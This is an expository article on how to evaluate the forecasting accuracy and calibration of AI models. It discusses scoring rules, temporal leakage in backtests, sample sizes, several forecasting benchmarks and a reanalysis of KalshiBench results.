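A Brier score means little without a baseline score on the same questions. The simplest baselines are a constant 50% forecast and the base rate. For petrol prices, a more demanding baseline would start from last month's price and allow for the usual monthly change. Tiwari and colleagues averaged several simple statistical methods of this kind for questions about economic and conflict data.

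Human and market forecasts are harder to beat, but they must date from the same time as the system's. Tiwari and colleagues used the last market price recorded at or before each forecast date, and economic figures as they stood on that date, without later revisions. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) instead compares a model's confidence with the crowd's last forecast before the question was settled. By then the crowd may have learned almost everything about the outcome, so a model that was sensibly unsure months earlier can get a poor score. The paper's formula also turns a crowd forecast of 100% for the right outcome into a target confidence of only 73%, so the target isn't a probability that a calibrated forecaster could aim for.

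### Waiting, settling and dropping questions

Results that arrive early can give a false picture of calibration. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether something will happen during the year, each with a 30% chance, and the events are equally likely in any month. By the end of June, about 15 questions will have settled as yes, but none can settle as no until the year ends. If the test were scored then, a forecaster who correctly said 30% each time would seem to have given probabilities that were far too low, because every settled question came out yes. The solution is to wait until each question's deadline to score it, even if the outcome is known earlier.

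Whoever settles the questions should not see the forecasts. People and automated systems both settle some questions wrongly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and they report error rates of 1–5% for a system that settled questions with an AI search tool. As with faulty answer keys for trivia, these errors distort the results most where stated confidence is highest.

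Some questions become impossible to settle, for example when a match is abandoned or an agency stops publishing its figures. The usual remedy is to cancel the question for everyone. Yuan and colleagues dropped questions that Metaculus had marked as ambiguous and those whose criteria had changed after people made forecasts.

Cancelling questions can bias a test if the reason for cancelling is related to the outcome. Suppose a tester asks whether a company's autumn revenue will exceed $10 million, and the company goes bankrupt in the summer. Cancelling the question would remove the kind of surprise that a cautious forecaster had allowed for, so the tester should specify in advance that bankruptcy counts as no. If a dispute can't be resolved, the tester can calculate the results under each answer and report whether the conclusion changes.

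### Asking about events that have already happened

A live test on questions that close in six months takes at least six months, and by then the model's developer may have replaced it. Many researchers therefore use retrospective forecasting, also called backtesting. They ask a model about past events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, and have it answer as if on an earlier date. They can score hundreds of answers the same day and repeat the test with different instructions.

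Usable questions for such tests are becoming scarcer. Paleka and colleagues show that companies have been releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, which leaves fewer past events that a new model can't have read about. To compare several models on the same questions, a tester has to use events that happened after the latest of their cutoffs.

Asking about older events and telling the model to ignore what happened later only partly solves this problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage.

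The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes of the 2024 questions or known more of the news leading up to them, but the instruction ruled out using either.

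Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether later events influenced its forecast. Li and colleagues found no mention of later events in more than 98% of the reasoning they checked, yet the scores still showed an advantage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) has the model list every fact it uses and the date it became public. The list may expose obvious leaks, but a model can still leave out a fact that influenced its forecast.

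### How answers leak in

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leaks through the material a model is given from leaks through its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Removing every suspicious article from that material does not remove what the model has already memorised.

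Search engines are a major source of leaks in backtests. Google and DuckDuckGo both let users limit results by date, and many researchers have relied on this feature. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters on 393 Metaculus questions. They fetched about 100 pages for each question, allowing only results from before it opened. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after that date, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages, and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

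Some leaks came from pages with old dates that contained newer information. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database dated 2017 that had been updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article displayed beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war made it easy to answer a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

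Such leaks make search seem to improve a model's forecasts greatly. El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.11 with the pages that contained major leaks, but 0.24 with only pages free of later information, the same as with no search. On these questions, a tester who trusted the date filter would have credited forecasting skill for an improvement that came entirely from the leaks.

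Checking each page would not catch every leak of later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and the top results were about US politics. That date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021, so the search engine was using later information to rank old pages. Deleting pages that contain later information can also make the evidence unrealistically good. An article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome may be deleted because someone later updated it, although a forecaster at the time would have read it.

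*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models read only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, from a saved collection that never changes. It compares their forecasts with the outcome and with the market price on the forecast date. The drawback is that models can't consult a newspaper or an official report unless someone quoted it on Reddit.

Stated knowledge cutoffs are not exact. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. Asked when Biden had met Xi that year, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had been discussing a meeting since October. Companies also sometimes add newer facts to the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Tiwari and colleagues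 therefore left at least 31 days between a model's cutoff and the forecast date. Using only events from after the model's release is safer still, but leaves fewer questions.

A tester can also check directly for memorised outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on models that read central bank statements, gives a model only a date and asks about an economic outcome it could have learned only from text written after that date. Beating chance on such questions doesn't prove memorisation, because a model may also do so by giving the most common outcome.

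The wording of a question can reveal the answer even to a model that knows nothing about the event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 using only questions with known outcomes could include this one only if the answer was no. They found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier set and at least 10% in another. To avoid it, a tester should use a question only if either answer could have been established by the date of the test.

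Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in such a set is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this before it happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no articles. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. If such a simple model does well without evidence, the questions contain clues to their answers.

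### Telling a leak from fresh knowledge

The standard check for leaks compares a model's scores on events from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate a leak when there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions in this set. A model's training data describes the world just after its cutoff better than the world a year later, so its forecasts can get worse with time even if the data included none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to separate this effect from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions there are.

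Even partial leaks can distort Brier scores badly. Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. This is 75% of the reduction the model would get from knowing the answer, though its forecast still appears unsure. In general, if a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the error falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*).

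Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden change at the cutoff. General knowledge should fade gradually as events get further away, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. Another method compares the model with a second model that has a different cutoff and can't have seen the outcomes, but whose knowledge fades in a similar way.

To test their methods, they trained two copies of a model on almost identical documents about forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy did no better on questions without such documents, but its Brier score was 0.063 better on questions with 64 of them. Among current models, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, using 60 questions on one side of the date and 339 on the other. They describe this as a sign of leakage, though it could also reflect other effects of the leaked material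 on later forecasts. Four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump in a less precise comparison between companies' models, but that comparison could not have reliably detected leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

Retrospective tests are useful for trying out instructions and finding faulty questions, but claims about how well a model forecasts should rest on a live test. Metaculus describes its live benchmark as "guaranteed leak-proof" because nobody knows the answers when the models reply. The final outcomes can't leak, but a system can still copy the crowd's forecasts or answer a question whose outcome is almost certain by the time the question opens.

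### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test with 1,000 new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program creates the others by filling in templates with public data. One example is whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now. Half of the 1,000 are combinations of two questions, which require a probability for each possible pair of outcomes. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time for people to answer them all by hand.

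Each data question in ForecastBench has eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, so results for the shortest arrive quickly. Until a market question settles, ForecastBench scores the forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives early results, but a system that copies the crowd will get an almost perfect score on these questions. ForecastBench also fills in missing forecasts, using the crowd's forecast for market questions and 50% for data questions. Calibration would therefore be easier to interpret if the tester counted only the system's own forecasts on settled questions.

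ForecastBench is automated, which makes its questions somewhat less varied. In 2024, half of the available questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. The released sets are more balanced because the program is designed to draw equally from nine sources. But five of those sources supply only template questions, so much of the test resembles predicting whether a number will rise or fall.

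### FutureEval

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February 2026 to bring together its comparisons of AI models, bots and people. For the model ranking, Metaculus gives each major model the same instructions and usually the same news service. It counts only forecasts made within a year of the model's first one, since forecasts tend to get worse as training data ages. In the tournaments, outside developers can enter bots with their own search tools and instructions. A season has 300 to 500 questions, according to the summer tournament announcement (Metaculus, 2026). A smaller series, MiniBench, has about 60 questions every two weeks, and software writes and settles them all.

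FutureEval also has a strong human baseline. In spring 2026, ten experienced forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It compared the Pros with ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions. Choosing the best ten on the same 99 would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them.

This care limits the number of questions. The margin of error for the difference between the Pros and the bots was wide enough that either side could have been ahead. FutureEval's main scores also compare forecasters with each other, so a high rank doesn't show that a bot is well calibrated. To check calibration, a tester would have to compare the bot's probabilities with the outcomes. Because the questions are new each season, a bot's score can also change when the bot hasn't.

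### SocietyBench

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) use past events but try to make them unrecognisable. They used news reports and social media posts to build dated timelines of five events, including a dispute over US tariffs and the attempt to ban TikTok. They then replaced every name and moved all the dates in a timeline by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction, which preserved the order of events and the gaps between them. At 25 points in each timeline, a model reads what has happened so far and predicts what comes next.

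Wang and colleagues released a disguised event only if three language models had all failed to identify it. They also put the real names and dates back to see how much this helped the models. The calibration score rose by only 1.0 point out of 100 on average, which suggests that the models weren't relying on their memory of names. But a model that had recognised the event despite the disguise would also show little change.

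The disguise also removes knowledge that a forecaster should be allowed to use. Someone who knows how often a particular president has postponed tariffs can make a better prediction than someone who reads about an invented leader. And a model can't search for more information about invented people.

SocietyBench's main calibration score also rewards exaggeration, because it uses the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome without squaring it. If each event in a set has a 60% chance, an honest forecaster who says 60% scores 52 points on average, while one who says 100% scores 60. Wang and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order under the Brier score, so the ranking may be sound, but the points are a poor measure of calibration.

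### Related questions that fail together

SocietyBench has 25,364 calibration questions in each language, but they cover only five events. If a model misjudges the tariff dispute, it may get hundreds of questions wrong for the same reason. Live tests have the same problem when many questions depend on one election or a sudden fall in share prices.

Suppose a test includes 1,000 policy questions that depend on which of two candidates wins an election, and each candidate has a 50% chance. Each policy has an 80% chance if the first candidate wins and 20% if the second does. A forecaster who doesn't know the winner should say 50% every time, for a Brier score of 0.25. One who bets on the first candidate says 80% every time and scores about 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 if not, or 0.34 on average. But if many systems take part and some bet on each candidate, those that bet on the winner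 will beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test in separate periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that the same event doesn't decide the results twice.

Statisticians can estimate how much information related questions provide. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about

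$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 questions in five groups of 200, a correlation of just 0.05 reduces the effective number to about 91. Tiwari and colleagues grouped their 4,974 questions into 4,119 sets of related ones, so most of theirs stood alone. When calculating a margin of error, a tester should resample whole groups of questions instead of single ones, as Zhang and Stadie did.

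### How many questions a test needs

Suppose each event in a test has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% every time and another says 50%. The second always has a squared error of 0.25. The first has an error of 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. She therefore beats her rival by 0.09 on 60% of the questions and loses by 0.11 on the other 40%. Her average advantage is

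$$0.6 \times 0.09 - 0.4 \times 0.11 = 0.01$$

Luck makes this small advantage hard to see. The difference on a single question is either 0.09 or −0.11, which are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is

$$0.20 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.098$$

The standard error of the average over *n* independent questions is 0.098/√*n*. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. For this, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power. The number of questions is therefore

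$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.098}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 750$$

The number falls quickly as the difference between the forecasts grows:

| True chance, which one forecaster states | Rival's forecast | Average advantage in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | about 750 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | about 165 |

The Pros and bots shared 99 questions in spring 2026. A test with that many questions would detect the 10-point difference in the middle row about 17% of the time. A season of FutureEval has 300 to 500 questions, so reaching 750 would take about two seasons. The tester would need more questions if many were related, about 1,350 for groups of five with a correlation of 0.2.

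Measuring one forecaster's calibration takes fewer questions than comparing two forecasters by Brier score. If a system gives events a 50% chance and they happen 60% of the time, about 190 independent questions are enough to detect the gap with the same power. The comparison needs four times as many because forecasts of 50% and 60% would tie if the events happened 55% of the time, so the tester has to tell 60% from 55%, which is half the gap. But the system's forecast has to be about 50% on all 190 questions. A tester who also wants to check forecasts of 70% or 90% needs enough questions at each of those levels too.

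## Asking for a probability and scoring it

Even a test with enough questions can produce wrong scores if the tester misreads a system's probabilities. Suppose a tester asks whether petrol will cost more than $4.00 a gallon next month, and a model replies "no, 80%". The 80% could be the model's confidence in "no" or the probability it gives to "yes". If petrol stays below $4.00, the model's squared error is 0.04 under the first reading and 0.64 under the second.

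### Probability of "yes" or confidence in the answer

On a yes-or-no question, a tester can convert a model's confidence in its answer into a probability of "yes", or the reverse, as long as the tester knows which of the two the model gave. A "no" with 80% confidence is a 20% probability of "yes", and the Brier score is the same either way.

The ECE, however, can depend on whether answers are grouped by the probability of "yes" or by the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose events that a model gives an 80% chance happen 70% of the time, and events that it gives a 20% chance happen 10% of the time. Grouped by the probability of "yes", its ECE is 0.10. Grouped by confidence, all its answers fall in one group, at 80%. It is right on 70% of its "yes" answers and 90% of its "no" answers, so with equal numbers of each it is right 80% of the time and its ECE is 0. The first grouping shows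 that the model's probabilities for events are too high, and the second shows that its confidence in its answers is not too high overall. Both results are correct, so a report has to state which grouping it used.

It is safest to ask only for the probability of "yes" and infer the answer from it, because then no separate answer can contradict the number. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a test that asks for a yes-or-no prediction and a rating from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely". Even with verbal labels like these, the instructions need to make clear whether "unlikely" refers to the event or to the prediction being right.

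### The scale

Psychologists often use a scale from 50% to 100% for questions with two options, since anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should switch to the other one. With five options the scale would have to start at 20%. A scale from 0 to 100 works for any number of options, but the instructions need to specify which number represents a guess. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has four options per question, so its instructions give 25 as that number.

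Models use very little of the confidence scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100 for every model. Dai and Wang measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, where a score of 1 means as well as its performance on the task allows. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the 0–100 scale and 0.95 on the 0–20 scale.

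On a scale from 60 to 100, it scored only 0.69. But 60 meant "no confidence" on that scale, and Dai and Wang converted it to 0 before scoring. They therefore scored an answer of 80 as 50%, even if the model was using 80 to mean 80%. The drop may be weak evidence about the psychologists' scale, where 80 means 80%.

### One number or several

When a question has more than two options, the tester can ask for a probability for each. These don't always add up to 100%, so Michael and colleagues divided each number by the total. If a model gives four options 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the total is 150%, and its confidence in the top option falls from 60% to 40%. This step can affect a result about overconfidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often gave several candidate answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, and remained overconfident.

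Asking a model for a second answer can still improve its calibration. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories. Its ECE was 0.24 when they asked for one category and its probability, and 0.20 when they asked for the two most likely categories with a probability for each.

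Another, less promising method is to ask for several estimates of the same probability. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an example in which a model gave five estimates between 0.5% and 5%, each with a weight. Their weighted average was 1.9%, and the model's single estimate in a separate conversation was 2%. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the same estimates with or without the weights made almost no difference, so the error rose because the request for weights changed the estimates themselves.

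### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

Some companies also provide the probability of the answer's tokens. According to Steyvers and Peters, this probability usually separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than a number the model states, but the comparison depends on the text that comes before the answer.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had already given and measured their token probabilities after different instructions. After the question alone, the answers had an average probability of 15% and an AUROC of 0.57. After the original instruction, which had asked for a best guess and its probability, the figures were 73% and 0.76. The models' stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so token probabilities looked worse than stated ones after the question alone and better after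 the original instruction.

Token probabilities can also misstate a model's forecast when it reasons before answering. A model that has just argued at length for "no" will almost certainly write "no" next, even if it estimated the chance of "yes" at 30% in its reasoning.

Agreement between repeated answers is also a crude measure. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for each answer four times, so confidence could take only a few values. They scored five methods by how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. Agreement ranked first when they drew straight lines between the few possible cut-offs, but last when they used steps. They recommend steps, because a user can't choose a cut-off between the available ones. Averaging the confidence the model stated in its four replies gave a better AUROC than agreement did, 0.68 against 0.57. For forecasts, averaging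 also avoids treating a model as certain just because it names the favourite every time.

### Why some scores reward honesty

A score rewards honesty if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. The Brier score does this. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and states *r*, she expects a squared error of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), but she can make (*r* − *p*)² zero by stating *r* = *p*. If she believes 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% gives 0.25.

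The logarithmic score, the same penalty that pretraining uses, also has its best expected value at *r* = *p*. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A mistake at 99% scores 4.6, and one at 99.9% scores 6.9, compared with Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998. A mistake at 100% has an infinite penalty, so a single one would make the overall penalty infinite for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers therefore cap the stated probability, but the choice of cap can change which model ranks first.

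Accuracy doesn't reward honest probabilities, because a forecaster who believes 51% can state 99% without changing her accuracy score. ECE can even favour a forecaster who hides what he knows. Suppose 100 questions consist of ten with a 5% chance of "yes", ten with 15%, and so on up to 95%. An ideal forecaster states every chance exactly, but luck makes the share of "yes" answers in each group of ten differ from her forecast, so her ECE averages about 0.10. A rival who says 50% every time has a single group of 100, where luck evens out more, so his ECE averages about 0.03. The Brier score ranks them correctly, giving her an average of 0.17 and him a worse 0.25.

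More questions would help the ideal forecaster here, but not in an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025). The true chances in that example lie anywhere between one third and two thirds, so an honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice. If every distinct number forms its own group, her ECE is at least 0.33 however many questions she answers. The paper proposes a measure that does reward honesty. It splits the forecasts at a random cut-off, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all cut-offs.

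That solution applies when all the forecasts come before any outcome. If outcomes arrive between forecasts, a forecaster can make her record look better calibrated by misstating her beliefs. For example, if too many of the events she gave 50% have happened, she can give 50% to another event that she knows won't happen. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that in this setting no measure can reward honesty perfectly and still separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

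The Brier score also has a loophole if the tester applies it only to the chosen answer on questions with several options. A model could name an Oscar nominee with no chance of winning, state 0% and get a perfect score. Even without such gaming, the scores can rank models wrongly. A model that guesses among four options and says 25% scores 0.19, while one that is right 60% of the time and says 60% scores 0.24, which is worse. Brier's original version, which counts every option, ranks them correctly, giving the guesser 0.75 and the better model 0.59 if the better model spreads the remaining 40% evenly across the other options.

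### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a calibration test with questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Nel drew 300 questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, by which time the training data of all five tested models had ended. The answer to about 40% of the questions was "yes".

Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that reasons at length, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five models. When GPT-5.2-XHigh gave at least 90% confidence, it was right only 33.7% of the time, according to the paper. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse and that only Claude did better than always stating the base rate.

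The paper's tables suggest a different explanation. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". But the prompt ended with the instruction that if the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in whichever answer it gave.

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and "yes" 69 times, yet only one of the 300 numbers it gave was below 50%. Since 257 of the numbers were 60% or more, at least 188 of its "no" answers came with a number that high. These numbers would contradict its answers if they were probabilities of "yes". GPT-5.2 was evidently stating its confidence in "no", but the scoring used each number as the probability of "yes".

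The 33.7% is the share of questions in the group that came out "yes" (35 of 104, not far from the 40% in the whole test), rather than the share GPT-5.2 answered correctly. Multiplying each confidence group's "accuracy" by its size and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of questions in the test that came out "yes". GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. Another table in the paper does count wrong answers, and it shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7% of the time when more than 90% sure. This is still poor, since its confidence in that group averaged 96%.

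### Scoring the numbers as confidence

The tables allow a partial correction. GPT-5.2's mean confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy 65.3%, so it was overconfident by 14.8 points on average. Its ECE must therefore be at least 0.148, and would equal 0.148 if the model was overconfident in every group. The error rates that Nel gives for confidence above 70%, 80% and 90% suggest that it was.

The Brier score can also be estimated. If *c* is the confidence in an answer and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

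$$\text{mean}(c^2) - 2\,\text{mean}(cz) + \text{mean}(z)$$

The mean of *z* is the accuracy. The mean of *cz* can be calculated from the mean confidence on all answers and on wrong ones, and the confidence groups give a close estimate of the mean of *c*². For GPT-5.2, the result is 0.6619 − 2 × 0.5344 + 0.6533 = 0.246, far below the published 0.433. The same method gives 0.430 if the numbers are treated as probabilities of "yes", so the estimate is fairly accurate.

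The table shows the same calculation for all five models. A number below 50% counts as confidence in the opposite outcome, so 30% becomes 70%. Nel appears to have calculated the averages the same way.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published ECE | Overconfidence (points) | Published Brier score | Re-estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.216 |
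| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 | 0.339 | 0.222 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 | 0.347 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 | 0.433 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 | 0.346 | 0.261 |

Claude gave almost as many numbers below 50% as "no" answers, so it mostly interpreted the prompt in the way Nel's scoring assumed. The published ranking therefore partly measures how each model interpreted one sentence in the prompt. Claude still comes first after the correction, but DeepSeek is close behind, and GPT-5.2 is no longer last. Always stating the base rate would score 0.241. By the new estimates, three models do better than that and the other two do slightly worse, though 300 questions are too few to be sure of such small differences.

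Nel's conclusion about reasoning loses most of its support. The three models the paper describes as reasoning at length, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, are still the most overconfident, but the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways.

All of this is inferred from published tables. It assumes each model used the numbers consistently, which is doubtful for Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, since both seem to have mixed the two meanings. Confirming it would require each model's answer and number for every question. Nel posted the paper on 17 December 2025, and its version history listed no correction by the end of January 2026.

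The inference also fits a separate result from Dai and Wang, who asked GPT-5.2 how confident it was in its own answers and found an average ECE of 0.08. Their questions were easier and not about the future, so a higher ECE on Kalshi's questions would be expected, but one nearly five times as high would be surprising.

### Luck in small confidence groups

Claude's worst result in KalshiBench also needs closer examination. Claude gave 20 events a probability of 90% or more, and 14 of them (70%) happened. Its forecasts for these events averaged 94.6%, so Nel reports a gap of nearly 25 points.

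The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true overconfidence in this group could be from about 10 points to more than 45. One more hit would have cut the measured gap by 5 points. GPT-5.2's error rate at stated confidence above 90% is based on roughly 100 answers, so its interval is about 9 points either way.

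Luck also raises the ECE of a whole test, because it adds a gap in every group and the gaps can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities as Claude would have had an ECE of about 0.06 on average, half of Claude's published 0.120. Each of the ten groups had only 16 to 42 forecasts, far fewer than the roughly 190 needed to detect a 10-point error in forecasts of 50%.

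### Checks before believing a result

A reader who has only the published paper can run some of these checks, while others need the raw replies:

- **Ask something obvious.** Before the real test, ask the model whether it will snow in Dubai in July. If it replies "no, 99", it is stating confidence in its answer.
- **Compare answers with numbers.** If the scoring uses the probability of "yes", almost every "no" should come with a number below 50%.
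- **Add up the groups.** Their sizes should sum to the number of questions, and their average accuracy, weighted by size, should equal the overall accuracy. Qwen3's groups in KalshiBench hold 297 answers out of 300. The missing three were probably answers of exactly 100%, which fall outside a top group that stops just short of 100%. Michael and colleagues gave such answers a group of their own.
- **Look for missing replies.** KalshiBench has results for only 292 of Kimi-K2's 300 questions. If a model tends to refuse hard questions, leaving them out makes it look better calibrated. ConfidenceBench instead counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.
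- **Make sure everything refers to the same answer.** Kim and Kang require this of the stated confidence, the token probability and the mark for right or wrong. Token probabilities for the reference answer say nothing about the answer the model gave.
- **Try another way of marking.** *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The paper also rescored the answers provisionally, which left fewer wrong ones. Many of those still had high confidence, but the exact share depended on the scoring.
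- **Simulate a perfect forecaster.** Keep the model's probabilities, draw random outcomes that match them, and calculate the ECE a thousand times. If the model's real ECE falls within the usual range of these results, the test has not shown that it is miscalibrated.

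## How current AI systems do on future events

At the end of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems do about as well as skilled human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. A year earlier they were clearly behind. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. Superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

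For the best systems and short-run questions, this is evidence against the claim that future events are especially good at exposing weaknesses. The evidence is indirect, because neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval also tests the systems on equally difficult trivia questions.

### What parity on ForecastBench means

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14.

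None of these values is low enough to establish a difference, but they don't show equality either. A test with ten questions would hardly ever find a significant difference between two competent forecasters. To show parity, a tester would have to decide in advance on the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then collect enough questions to rule out a larger one.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis posted on a forum, gives the scores in August as 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. ForecastBench calculates this index from a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

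$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier}}\right)$$

A forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50 on the index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The one-point lead equals about 0.005 in Brier score. Dominus calculated each side's advantage over the market price on the day forecasts were due. It was 0.022 for Cassi, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040, and 0.017 for the superforecasters, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. The market questions alone therefore can't rule out a gap as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

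The comparison is more precise on dataset questions, which a program writes from public statistics, because the superforecasters have 521 settled forecasts on them, compared with 57 on market questions. AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute suggests that these questions suit AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

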